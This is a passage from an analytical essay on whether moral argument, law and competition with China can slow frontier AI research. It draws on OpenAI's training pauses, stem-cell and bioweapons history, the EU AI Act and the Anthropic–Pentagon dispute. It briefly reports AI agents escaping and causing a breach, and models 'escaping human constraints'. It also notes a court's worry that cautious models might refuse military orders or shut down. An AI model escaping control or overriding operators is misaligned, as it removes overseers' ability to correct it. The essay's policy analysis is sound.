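Accidents and arguments can also work together, as when the July attack helped change Amodei's mind. Years of warnings that such accidents were a sign of worse to come may have prepared OpenAI's managers to treat an escape as a reason to stop. A company that thought its critics foolish might have fixed the fault and kept training. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have stopped for as long, or at all, without those warnings.

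The September pause cannot settle whether the calls to slow down changed OpenAI's behaviour. Suppose an observer is initially 50 per cent confident that they did. She thinks the probability that the company would pause after the 20 September escape was 90 per cent if the calls had changed its behaviour and 70 per cent if they had not. Seeing the pause should then raise her confidence only to 56 per cent (0.9/1.6). A pause without an accident would be much stronger evidence. If she puts the probability of that at 30 per cent with a change and 5 per cent without one, seeing it should raise her confidence from 50 to 86 per cent (0.3/0.35).

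Anthropic's decision to delay training its next system comes closest to such a case, because Anthropic had not had an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. But the company had just released new models and had commercial reasons for choosing when to begin the next one. The delay would be stronger evidence if rivals gained on Anthropic and it still did not start early.

Comparing companies would also help. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had paused similar training after the July attack, argument would be the more natural explanation, since their own agents had not caused the breach. Internal records would be even better evidence. If the antitrust suit reaches discovery, the subscribers may obtain messages in which executives discussed why they were pausing and whether they expected rivals to follow.

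OpenAI may also have set itself a test. On 28 September, during its second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals for pacing soon. If the company one day does not start a profitable run because it cannot make the safety case, even though no escape prompted the decision and a rival is close behind, it will be much harder to argue that only accidents can stop it.

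## Whether the research moves to another country

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 held back one company. A law could hold back every company in a country, but people who expect moral argument to fail say the work would move abroad, because governments and investors in many countries will pay for it. There is some evidence from stem-cell research and biological weapons, since in each case one country held back while others carried on.

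### American limits on stem-cell research

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated human ones in 1998. Isolating them destroys an embryo, which many people consider wrong. Because of that objection, President George W. Bush decided in August 2001 that federal money could pay for research only on cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells) that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from anything the federal government funded.

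Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy affected American research. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted how many later papers cited them each year, in the United States and elsewhere. Because America's share might have fallen anyway as science grew in other countries, they made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, another 1998 breakthrough in cell biology, which the policy did not affect.

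By this comparison, American output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. The August policy came too late to explain most of the 2001 fall, which probably reflects uncertainty after the 2000 election.

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere in the country recovered only in part. The leading universities could raise private money. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, whereas the federal government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. Foreign colleagues also helped, and the number of papers that Americans wrote with scientists abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

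In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues give more credit for the recovery to state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007. Publications rose steeply in the states that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006 and fell in those that never did. State money may have sustained the recovery but did not start it, because the recovery had begun by 2004 and the first state to hand out research money, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

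Vakili and colleagues also found no significant effect on the American total. Between 1999 and 2010, Americans contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. This is compatible with the earlier finding. Most of the papers appeared late in the period, so a shortfall in the first few years hardly affects the total.

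Stricter rules had a more lasting effect in other countries. Ten countries with such rules, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 25 per cent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Most of the ten outlawed the research, so private donors could not keep it going.

Neither study shows how much research the world lost, because both measure American work against work elsewhere. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews with people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil who saw American reluctance as an opportunity. If scientists abroad expanded their work for that reason, they replaced some of what the United States gave up, and the comparison overstates the American decline.

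The stem-cell case therefore supports only the claim that when a government withdraws its own money from cheap research that remains legal, others can replace it within a few years. A similar policy would barely affect frontier AI, because private investors already pay for most of it. A law against the research itself would be harder to avoid, particularly because a leading system is so expensive to build.

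### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The American decision to give up biological weapons, which had encouraged Joy, came in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

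That programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some belonging to a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. If its leaders had expected a major war, it could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. American and British officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme, while Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. As of 2014, outsiders still could not inspect the three main military laboratories.

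The Soviet leaders benefited from other countries' restraint without practising any themselves. That doesn't show that American restraint moved the work to the Soviet Union, because the Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one.

The Soviets may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. After the 1969 announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the American programme was secretly continuing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped. If so, American deception helped destroy the trust that restraint depends on in an assurance game. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break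 the treaty.

A country that stops research after years of progress has already given its rivals a good deal to copy. Soviet scientists benefited from earlier American research. Leitenberg finds that virtually every direction of their work after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that American officials had carelessly published technical details.

### Who pays for frontier AI

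AI attracts far more money than either of those fields, and most of it is in the United States. Stanford's AI Index estimated that private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese ones. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

Chinese investment also comes from large technology companies and the state. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years, and the government created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. The European Union aims to raise €200 billion from public and private sources, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres. Anthropic raised more than three times that €20 billion by selling shares in November 2026.

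The Gulf states are rich enough to pay for frontier research, but much of their AI investment goes to American companies. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. The United Arab Emirates is also building a huge data-centre campus with American partners, and it needs American permission to import the chips. Many countries therefore fund frontier AI, but much of their money pays for research that the American government could restrict.

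A country that wanted to take over the work would also need chips and somewhere to run them. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, largely to American designs. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. Data centres are also difficult to build quickly. Some democracies struggle to attract them, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges those countries to remove obstacles such as slow permitting. That might help them share in AI's benefits, but it would also give more of them the means to continue the research if the United States stopped.

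China is currently the only country that could plausibly continue frontier research without American cooperation. Brookings describes Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups, as having much less computing power and capital than their American rivals and using more efficient methods to compensate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If the United States slowed down, it would therefore have only one determined and capable competitor, some months behind it.

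### How far ahead the American companies are

A lead is how many months of progress one developer or country is ahead of the next. Researchers can estimate the American lead by finding how long ago an American model could first do what the best Chinese model can do now.

The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that estimates of the American lead shrank from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. Parrack likewise puts the lead in research at a few months, but thinks the lead in computing power is worth several years. The Decoder reports an Anthropic scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. The scenario depends on tighter controls on chips and on efforts to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

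These figures differ partly because the Asia Society compares models that already exist, while Anthropic describes a future that it wants governments to bring about. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. Comparisons between released models leave out whatever American companies are using internally, so they may understate the American lead. The choice of test can also change the estimated gap by months, because a Chinese model may match an American one on a standard test but do worse on long tasks, or the reverse.

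Faster progress also makes a lead look shorter when it is measured in months. Suppose an American model is ahead of a Chinese one by an amount of capability that used to take six months to develop. If research now goes twice as fast, developing that much capability takes three months, even though the Chinese model is no closer in capability. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, so part of the apparent narrowing may come from faster progress at the frontier.

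Export controls have a mixed record. The gap narrowed while the United States tightened its chip controls, which suggests that denying chips does not by itself preserve a lead. But the gap might have closed completely without the controls.

### How much slowing a lead allows

If China does not join a slowdown, American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, as Amodei argues in a September essay discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026).

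Suppose that American companies run at a fraction v of full speed for T months while China continues at full speed. They complete vT months of progress and give up (1 − v)T. China draws level when they have given up their whole lead, L, so the slowdown can last

T = L / (1 − v)

Working at half speed for T months uses up T/2 months of a lead. A six-month lead therefore allows twelve months at half speed, and a three-month lead allows six. The table gives the longest slowdown, in months, at other speeds.

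| American speed | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Half | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Nine-tenths | 30 | 60 | 120 |

A milder slowdown can last longer than a complete stop, but it gains no more total time for safety research, because the delay cannot exceed the lead at any speed. Companies working at half speed for twelve months make six months of progress, so every later model arrives six months late, just as it would after a six-month stop.

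Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. If China did not slow down, this would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, at least four times the Asia Society's estimate. He made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, when a long lead seemed easier to imagine. He supposed that export controls might put the United States two years ahead, so it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. With a three-month lead, the same delay would leave it three months behind.

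He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Under the assumptions in the table, a slowdown by American companies would preserve that lead only if China slowed down too, or if other measures lengthened the lead as fast as the slowdown shortened it.

Smaller measures would cause much shorter delays. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would delay AI that fully automates such research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer wait could use up all of a three-month lead, while the shorter one would use up no more than about a third. Competition with China is a serious objection to a long American slowdown,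 but it doesn't justify rejecting a short wait.

The calculation also requires an accurate estimate of the lead. If American companies think they are six months ahead and run at half speed for a year, but are only three months ahead, they finish three months behind. A government that wanted a margin for error would have to end the slowdown sooner.

Bauschard asks why it would be so dangerous for another country to catch up. One country might have the best general model while another had better robots, cyber defences or factories. In his view, an advantage matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and a higher leaderboard rank does not show this. If he is right, a slowdown could continue after the lead was gone without causing disaster. He also criticises Amodei for assuming that Chinese AI systems would obey the Chinese state while warning that AI could escape human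 control. That criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei mentions the risk that Chinese projects lose control of their systems, then says these projects could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

Bauschard cites a warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or attack the American projects before it was too late. Lengthening the American lead to make room for a slowdown could therefore make China less willing to wait.

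### If the rival learns from the leader

The table is based on the assumption that Chinese companies would progress just as quickly if American companies slowed down. They might progress more slowly, because they learn from American models, for example by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). *America First*, an essay responding to the July statement, argues that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown might slow both countries without a treaty.

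Suppose a share c of China's speed comes from copying American models. When American companies slow down, that share slows in proportion, and the lead lasts for

T = L / [(1 − c)(1 − v)]

If half of China's progress comes from copying the leader, a leader six months ahead could work at half speed for 24 months before China caught up, compared with 12 months if China copied nothing. If China copied everything, it could never overtake the leader.

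Nobody has measured c reliably, and *America First* calls its own argument speculation. It also notes that Chinese laboratories have invented methods that American ones now use, so c must be below 1. The effect would also take time to appear, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already available. Still, people who warn that China copies American models cannot also assume that China would continue at full speed with less to copy.

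A spy who stole a model's weights, or the methods used to train it, could eliminate the lead overnight. Parrack argues that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state, and that pacing would give them time to do so. Part of the argument about China then favors pacing, because a company that races ahead with weak security may be doing much of China's research for it.

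The table also assumes both countries have the same top speed. Parrack thinks one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Gan's square-root rule gives almost the same figure, √3.5 or about 1.87. An American laboratory with that advantage could work at half speed and still almost match its Chinese rival, so a lead of a few months might last for years.

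But if American laboratories already had such an advantage, the gap should have widened, and the Asia Society reports that it narrowed. Copying could explain the narrowing, in which case slower American progress would slow China too. Or extra computing power may have mattered less while people still did most of the research. Parrack expects it to matter more as AI takes over that work. He also considers the objection that China could combine its laboratories' computing power while American companies could not. If three equal Chinese laboratories merged, the American laboratory's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to less than 1.2.

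Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Some could defend computer networks while others worked in the economy. That advantage could make parity tolerable, as long as a single model could not do something decisive before the defenders responded.

### What governments have said

World leaders discussed these questions at the United Nations in September 2026. Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026) that a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", and that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres then called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate and adopt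 common standards for testing models. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Finland and Norway do not train frontier models, so they would give up very little by slowing down. Their support is therefore weak evidence of what countries with a lot to lose would do. But they do have customers for AI products, and Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Losing one small country's market would hardly matter to an AI company, but losing many could make racing less profitable, even if none of those countries had a large data centre.

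Chinese officials have also expressed concern. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

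Neither statement commits China to slowing down. A government can regulate its companies' products while funding more capable models, and the Soviet Union made a much stronger public commitment by signing a treaty. Still, the *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to claim that the Chinese leadership thinks the danger is an American invention. *America First* reports that Chinese leaders have spoken against "new historical injustices" in AI. They would probably see a freeze that preserved the American lead as one of these, which suggests that an agreement would have to avoid preserving that lead.

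### Selfish reasons to pause

A state might stop AI capability research purely out of self-interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, applies to states Grace's point about racing, that an AI nobody controls would threaten its builder too. The builders of the atomic bomb understood how it would work, whereas a developer could win the race to build superintelligence and then discover that it cannot control it.

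The argument is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a pause by both sides is worth 0, and losing control costs D. If the chance of losing control is q, racing while the rival pauses is worth

(1 − q) − qD

which is negative when D is greater than (1 − q)/q. If q is 10 per cent, the state should pause if it considers disaster more than nine times as bad as victory is good. If q is 30 per cent, disaster need be only a little over twice as bad.

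As in Grace's model, this gives a state more reason to join a pause that its rival is observing than to stop alone. According to the KU Leuven paper, mistrust could still prevent a pause even when both sides would benefit from one, and current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain from racing. The paper claims only that a state's self-interest can favour a moratorium under some conditions.

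They write that moral appeals have "consistently failed to move the strategic needle". But they also say that states act on what they think they could lose, and that warnings about harm to humanity can change this perception. Scientists who speak out for moral reasons may therefore persuade a government to hold back out of self-interest. This would also suit a state that distrusts its rival's morals, which would only have to believe that the rival wanted to survive.

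China may also want something different from what American strategists assume. A commenter on the essay argues that the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea, and that Chinese policy focuses on spreading cheap models through industry. If that is right, China might not race ahead in response to an American slowdown. But its government could change its priorities if Chinese companies came close to the lead.

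## Whether restricting uses leaves basic research untouched

Governments that refuse to slow AI research may still forbid some uses of AI. These application restrictions leave everyone free to build the underlying model, which is why people who value research like them and people who think capability research is itself the danger dislike them. Both groups assume that banning a use has little effect on research, and most existing law supports that assumption.

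### The line in European law

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, draws this line in the most detail. Article 5 bans practices such as predicting from a personality profile alone whether someone will commit a crime, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

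Two exemptions protect research. Article 2(6) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to *Recital 25* (published at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A European laboratory may therefore build and test a system that reads emotions from faces, even though an employer may not use it on staff.

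In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the list of bans to AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The legislators explained in the preamble that developers remain free to make AI systems better at generating or altering images.

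They did place some duties on developers of general image models. A developer breaks the ban by selling either a system meant for such images or a general one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. The suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A ban on one use can therefore require a company to do extra work on a model with thousands of other uses. The company can do that work and still make the next model as capable as it likes.

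The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025, companies that put a new one on the European market have had to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The July amendment left them unchanged (Heuking, 2026) but postponed the duties for many high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, until December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

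A company that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations must do more testing and reporting, but it may still train a model ten times as large the following year. These rules could slow a company a little, because safety tests take time and staff. They could also give regulators the information needed to cap training compute, if regulators ever wanted to.

### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers

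Arms-control treaties made a similar distinction long before the AI Act. Armies used phosgene to kill soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

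The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids some research, since countries promise not to develop chemical weapons. A chemist may study how nerve agents affect the body in order to find an antidote, but may not look for a deadlier agent to use as a weapon. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes. Chemistry as a whole has continued under these rules. By 2023, the countries that had declared stockpiles had destroyed them all, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

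Quantities help inspectors judge purpose. If a plastics factory holds far more phosgene than it could use, inspectors can ask why. They get no such clue from an AI model, because a company can copy its weights at almost no cost, and the same weights might help a hospital read X-rays and an army choose targets. An inspector would have to look at what people do with each copy.

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is narrower still. It bans countries from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if these lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. The Red Cross and other campaigners persuaded governments to agree before blinding weapons were in wide use, which makes the protocol one of the clearer successes for moral argument about a military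 technology. But the campaigners did not object to laser physics, and the protocol gave physicists no reason to stop studying lasers.

### Why the training goes ahead

A company trains a general model once and then sells it for programming, office work, medicine and many other purposes. If a law forbids one of these uses, customers who buy it for the others still pay for the training.

The effect on research depends mostly on how much revenue the ban removes. Suppose a company cuts its research computing power in proportion to its lost revenue, and its speed of progress varies with the square root of that computing power, as in Gan's model. The table shows how much longer a year's research would then take.

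| Revenue lost | Research speed | Extra time for a year's research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% of before | 9 days |
| 10% | 95% | 20 days |
| 50% | 71% | 5 months |
| 90% | 32% | 26 months |

Banning a use that brings in a twentieth of a company's revenue would delay the company's research by about a week or two. The delay could be shorter if the company borrowed money or cut other spending. Most of the practices banned by Article 5 of the EU AI Act bring frontier developers very little revenue.

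A ban on a harmful use might even speed up research by removing a reason to avoid it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, made this point about Google in Discover's 2018 article *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. If a treaty banned such weapons, he argued, the company's researchers could work on AI for defence without fearing that somebody would use it to kill people. Misuse and malicious use were also the most common worries in Karanam's count of what AI researchers feared. A researcher with those worries who trusted the law to prevent misuse could feel more comfortable working on stronger models.

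### What happened to modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops are the best evidence that restrictions on a product can damage the research behind it. European campaigners objected mainly to growing and eating these crops, and few of them wanted biologists to stop studying plant genes. Between October 1998 and May 2004, the EU approved no new modified crops. Several governments blocked applications until stricter rules were in place, although the EU had passed no ban.

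Research soon declined. Applications to run field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In a survey published for the European Commission in 2003, roughly two in five of the companies and institutes that replied said they had cancelled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years, and they blamed an unclear legal situation and an uncertain market. Approvals resumed in 2004, but much of the industry did not recover. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina because too few Europeans accepted the technology. Farmers in the EU still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain.

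Lost revenue explains much of this. A company that develops a modified crop has to sell seed to farmers, and if European farmers may not plant it, the company loses almost all its expected European income. This case is close to the last row of the table, while the AI uses that governments have banned belong near the first. A law that kept general-purpose chatbots off the market would resemble the crop rules more closely than a ban on using AI to read employees' emotions does.

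Legal uncertainty added to the damage. A company can plan around a clear ban by working on something else, but a pending application that might be approved next year, or never, ties up money indefinitely. AI companies could face a similar problem if regulators had to approve each new model and had no deadline. In the July 2026 amendment, European legislators did the opposite, spelling out what developers could still do and giving them more time.

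The effect of stigma is harder to measure. Activists tore up trial plots, and scientists who worked on modified crops had to defend themselves in public. Some students and researchers probably chose other fields as a result, as Miller expects AI researchers to do, but nobody knows how many would have stayed if the law had been the only obstacle. Stigma also made the legal obstacles harder to overcome, since few people defend unpopular research when its permits are late.

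The crop rules also restricted some research directly, because scientists needed permission to plant an experimental crop outdoors. Laboratory work on plant genes went on, often with the same methods. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research but not tests in real-world conditions. Frontier AI research may also depend more on sales than plant biology does, because universities can study genes with public grants, while only a company with large revenues or generous investors can train a frontier model.

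Even so, Europe did not stop the technology. Farmers worldwide planted about 28 million hectares of modified crops in 1998 and about 190 million in 2019. Companies moved their work to countries that welcomed it, much as people who expect moral argument to fail would predict. The European restrictions are good evidence that public disapproval can drive research out of a region, but they give little reason to expect it to reduce research worldwide.

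### Google and Project Maven

Moral pressure inside AI companies has mostly concerned uses too. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to withdraw from it. They also wanted a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". About a dozen people then resigned, according to Trajectory's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*, though Kelleher (2018) reported dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

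The protest partly worked. On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until March 2019 and that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. A week after the announcement, Google published principles under which it would refuse many kinds of weapons and surveillance work.

The data company Palantir took over Google's work on Maven. Google's contract had been worth only a few million dollars, but The Next Web reports that Palantir's investment in the programme has since grown to $13 billion. The protest letter had not asked Google to slow its general research, and the protest did not have that effect. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that other researchers quickly adopted.

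Employees had less success when they tried again. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse a deal that would put Google's Gemini models on classified military systems (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). They argued that a promise to forbid particular uses would not be enough, because in classified work harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Google signed within days, allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". Some of its British staff responded by starting a campaign to unionize, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

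Fortune (2026) attributes part of the difference to automation. As AI reduces the number of staff that technology companies need, employees find it harder to mount the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven. The 2018 letter also had several times as many signatures. Ethical objections may still influence smaller decisions. Google left a Pentagon drone-swarm programme in February, which became public on the day it confirmed the classified deal. The Next Web reports that Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg indicated that an internal ethics review had preceded the withdrawal.

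### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic went further than Google's managers and refused two uses itself. The fullest account is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

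Anthropic's two objections have different implications for research. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. A more capable model might be reliable enough, so someone who held only this objection would have a reason to continue capability research. Mass surveillance raised a further problem, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and more capable models would make this problem worse. Neither objection led Anthropic to propose building weaker models.

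On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had other vendors who had never raised these concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Alternatively, he might use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

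Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked. But she found no evidence that the company would sabotage its models, and noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior defence official had written that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

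In Washington, an appeals court upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that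 the court would probably grant it.

The majority's fear of a sudden shutdown is hard to reconcile with the evidence in California. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has it. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see whether anyone obeyed them. A model trained to be cautious might still refuse an order without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so the worry is not specific to Anthropic.

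The dispute is better evidence of motive than most public statements. Anthropic refused knowing that it would be punished, and told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's value had risen in the meantime, but Judge Lin attributed the rise to an earlier court order suspending the measures under review. Anthropic's leaders were evidently willing to risk a lot of money over a use they thought wrong.

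Anthropic's research continued despite the dispute. A $4 billion loss would equal about three weeks of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In April, while the dispute was in court, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities, and officials who had called the company a security threat were soon working with people who wanted to use the model. OpenAI had already signed a classified contract in February, and Google followed in April. If the government's measures had cost Anthropic most of its income, its research would have slowed, but less restrictive competitors would have gained its customers and could have spent the money on their own research.

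### When the use is AI research

Use and research are no longer distinct when people use AI to do AI research. A company that sets thousands of agents to design experiments and write training code is using a model it already has to build a more capable one. A law that restricted this use would directly restrict capability research.

A ban on using agents for research could slow a company far more than a ban on any commercial use. In the earlier example, people still do 40 per cent of the research and agents do the rest instantly, so work goes 2.5 times as fast as it would without agents. If the company could no longer use agents for research, its speed would fall by 60 per cent. By the calculation in the table above, a ban on some other use would have to remove 84 per cent of the company's revenue to slow it that much.

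The EU AI Act was not written with automated AI research in mind. Article 5 does not prohibit it, and the Act's exemptions for science may cover some of it. A model that a company also sells doesn't qualify under Article 2(6), because research is not its sole purpose. Article 2(8) exempts development only until someone puts the system into service, which includes a company's own first use of it in the EU. A company running research agents in Paris might therefore lose this exemption, though lawyers could argue that the agents are still part of developing the next model. Most frontier research takes place in the United States, and the Act would generally not cover a model that an American company used only in its own laboratories there and never sold in Europe.

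A workable restriction would have to define the forbidden use. AI research mostly requires ordinary programming and mathematics, so a developer cannot remove those skills from a model without ruining it for customers. An agent that corrects a faulty data-processing program might be helping a bank or preparing a training run. The rule would have to govern which jobs a company gives its agents, and inspectors would need records of those jobs. OpenAI already measures how much research effort its agents provide. Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit than chemical inspectors do, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. Outsiders could still use published models for AI research, but they would have much less computing power to test the agents' proposals.

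Forbidding scientists to use a tool such as an AI agent does restrict science, as some researchers will object. But states already restrict experiments that endanger people outside the laboratory, such as those on dangerous pathogens. Anyone who accepts bans on harmful uses has to judge scientists' use of agents by the same standard, asking how likely it is to produce systems that nobody can control. A researcher could conclude that the danger is small if people check each step, but large if thousands of agents work unsupervised for weeks.

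This gives moral argument a narrower target than capability research as a whole. Employees who objected to Maven didn't have to persuade their colleagues that building AI was wrong, and neither do engineers who object to unsupervised research agents. But these engineers face more resistance from managers, because Google could give up Maven without losing much, while a frontier company that gave up automated research would fall behind in its main business. Legislators could remove some of that disadvantage by binding every company at once, as Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement would. If they copied the EU's research exemptions into such a law unchanged, however, they could exempt much of the work they meant to slow.

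## Which policies remain under these pressures

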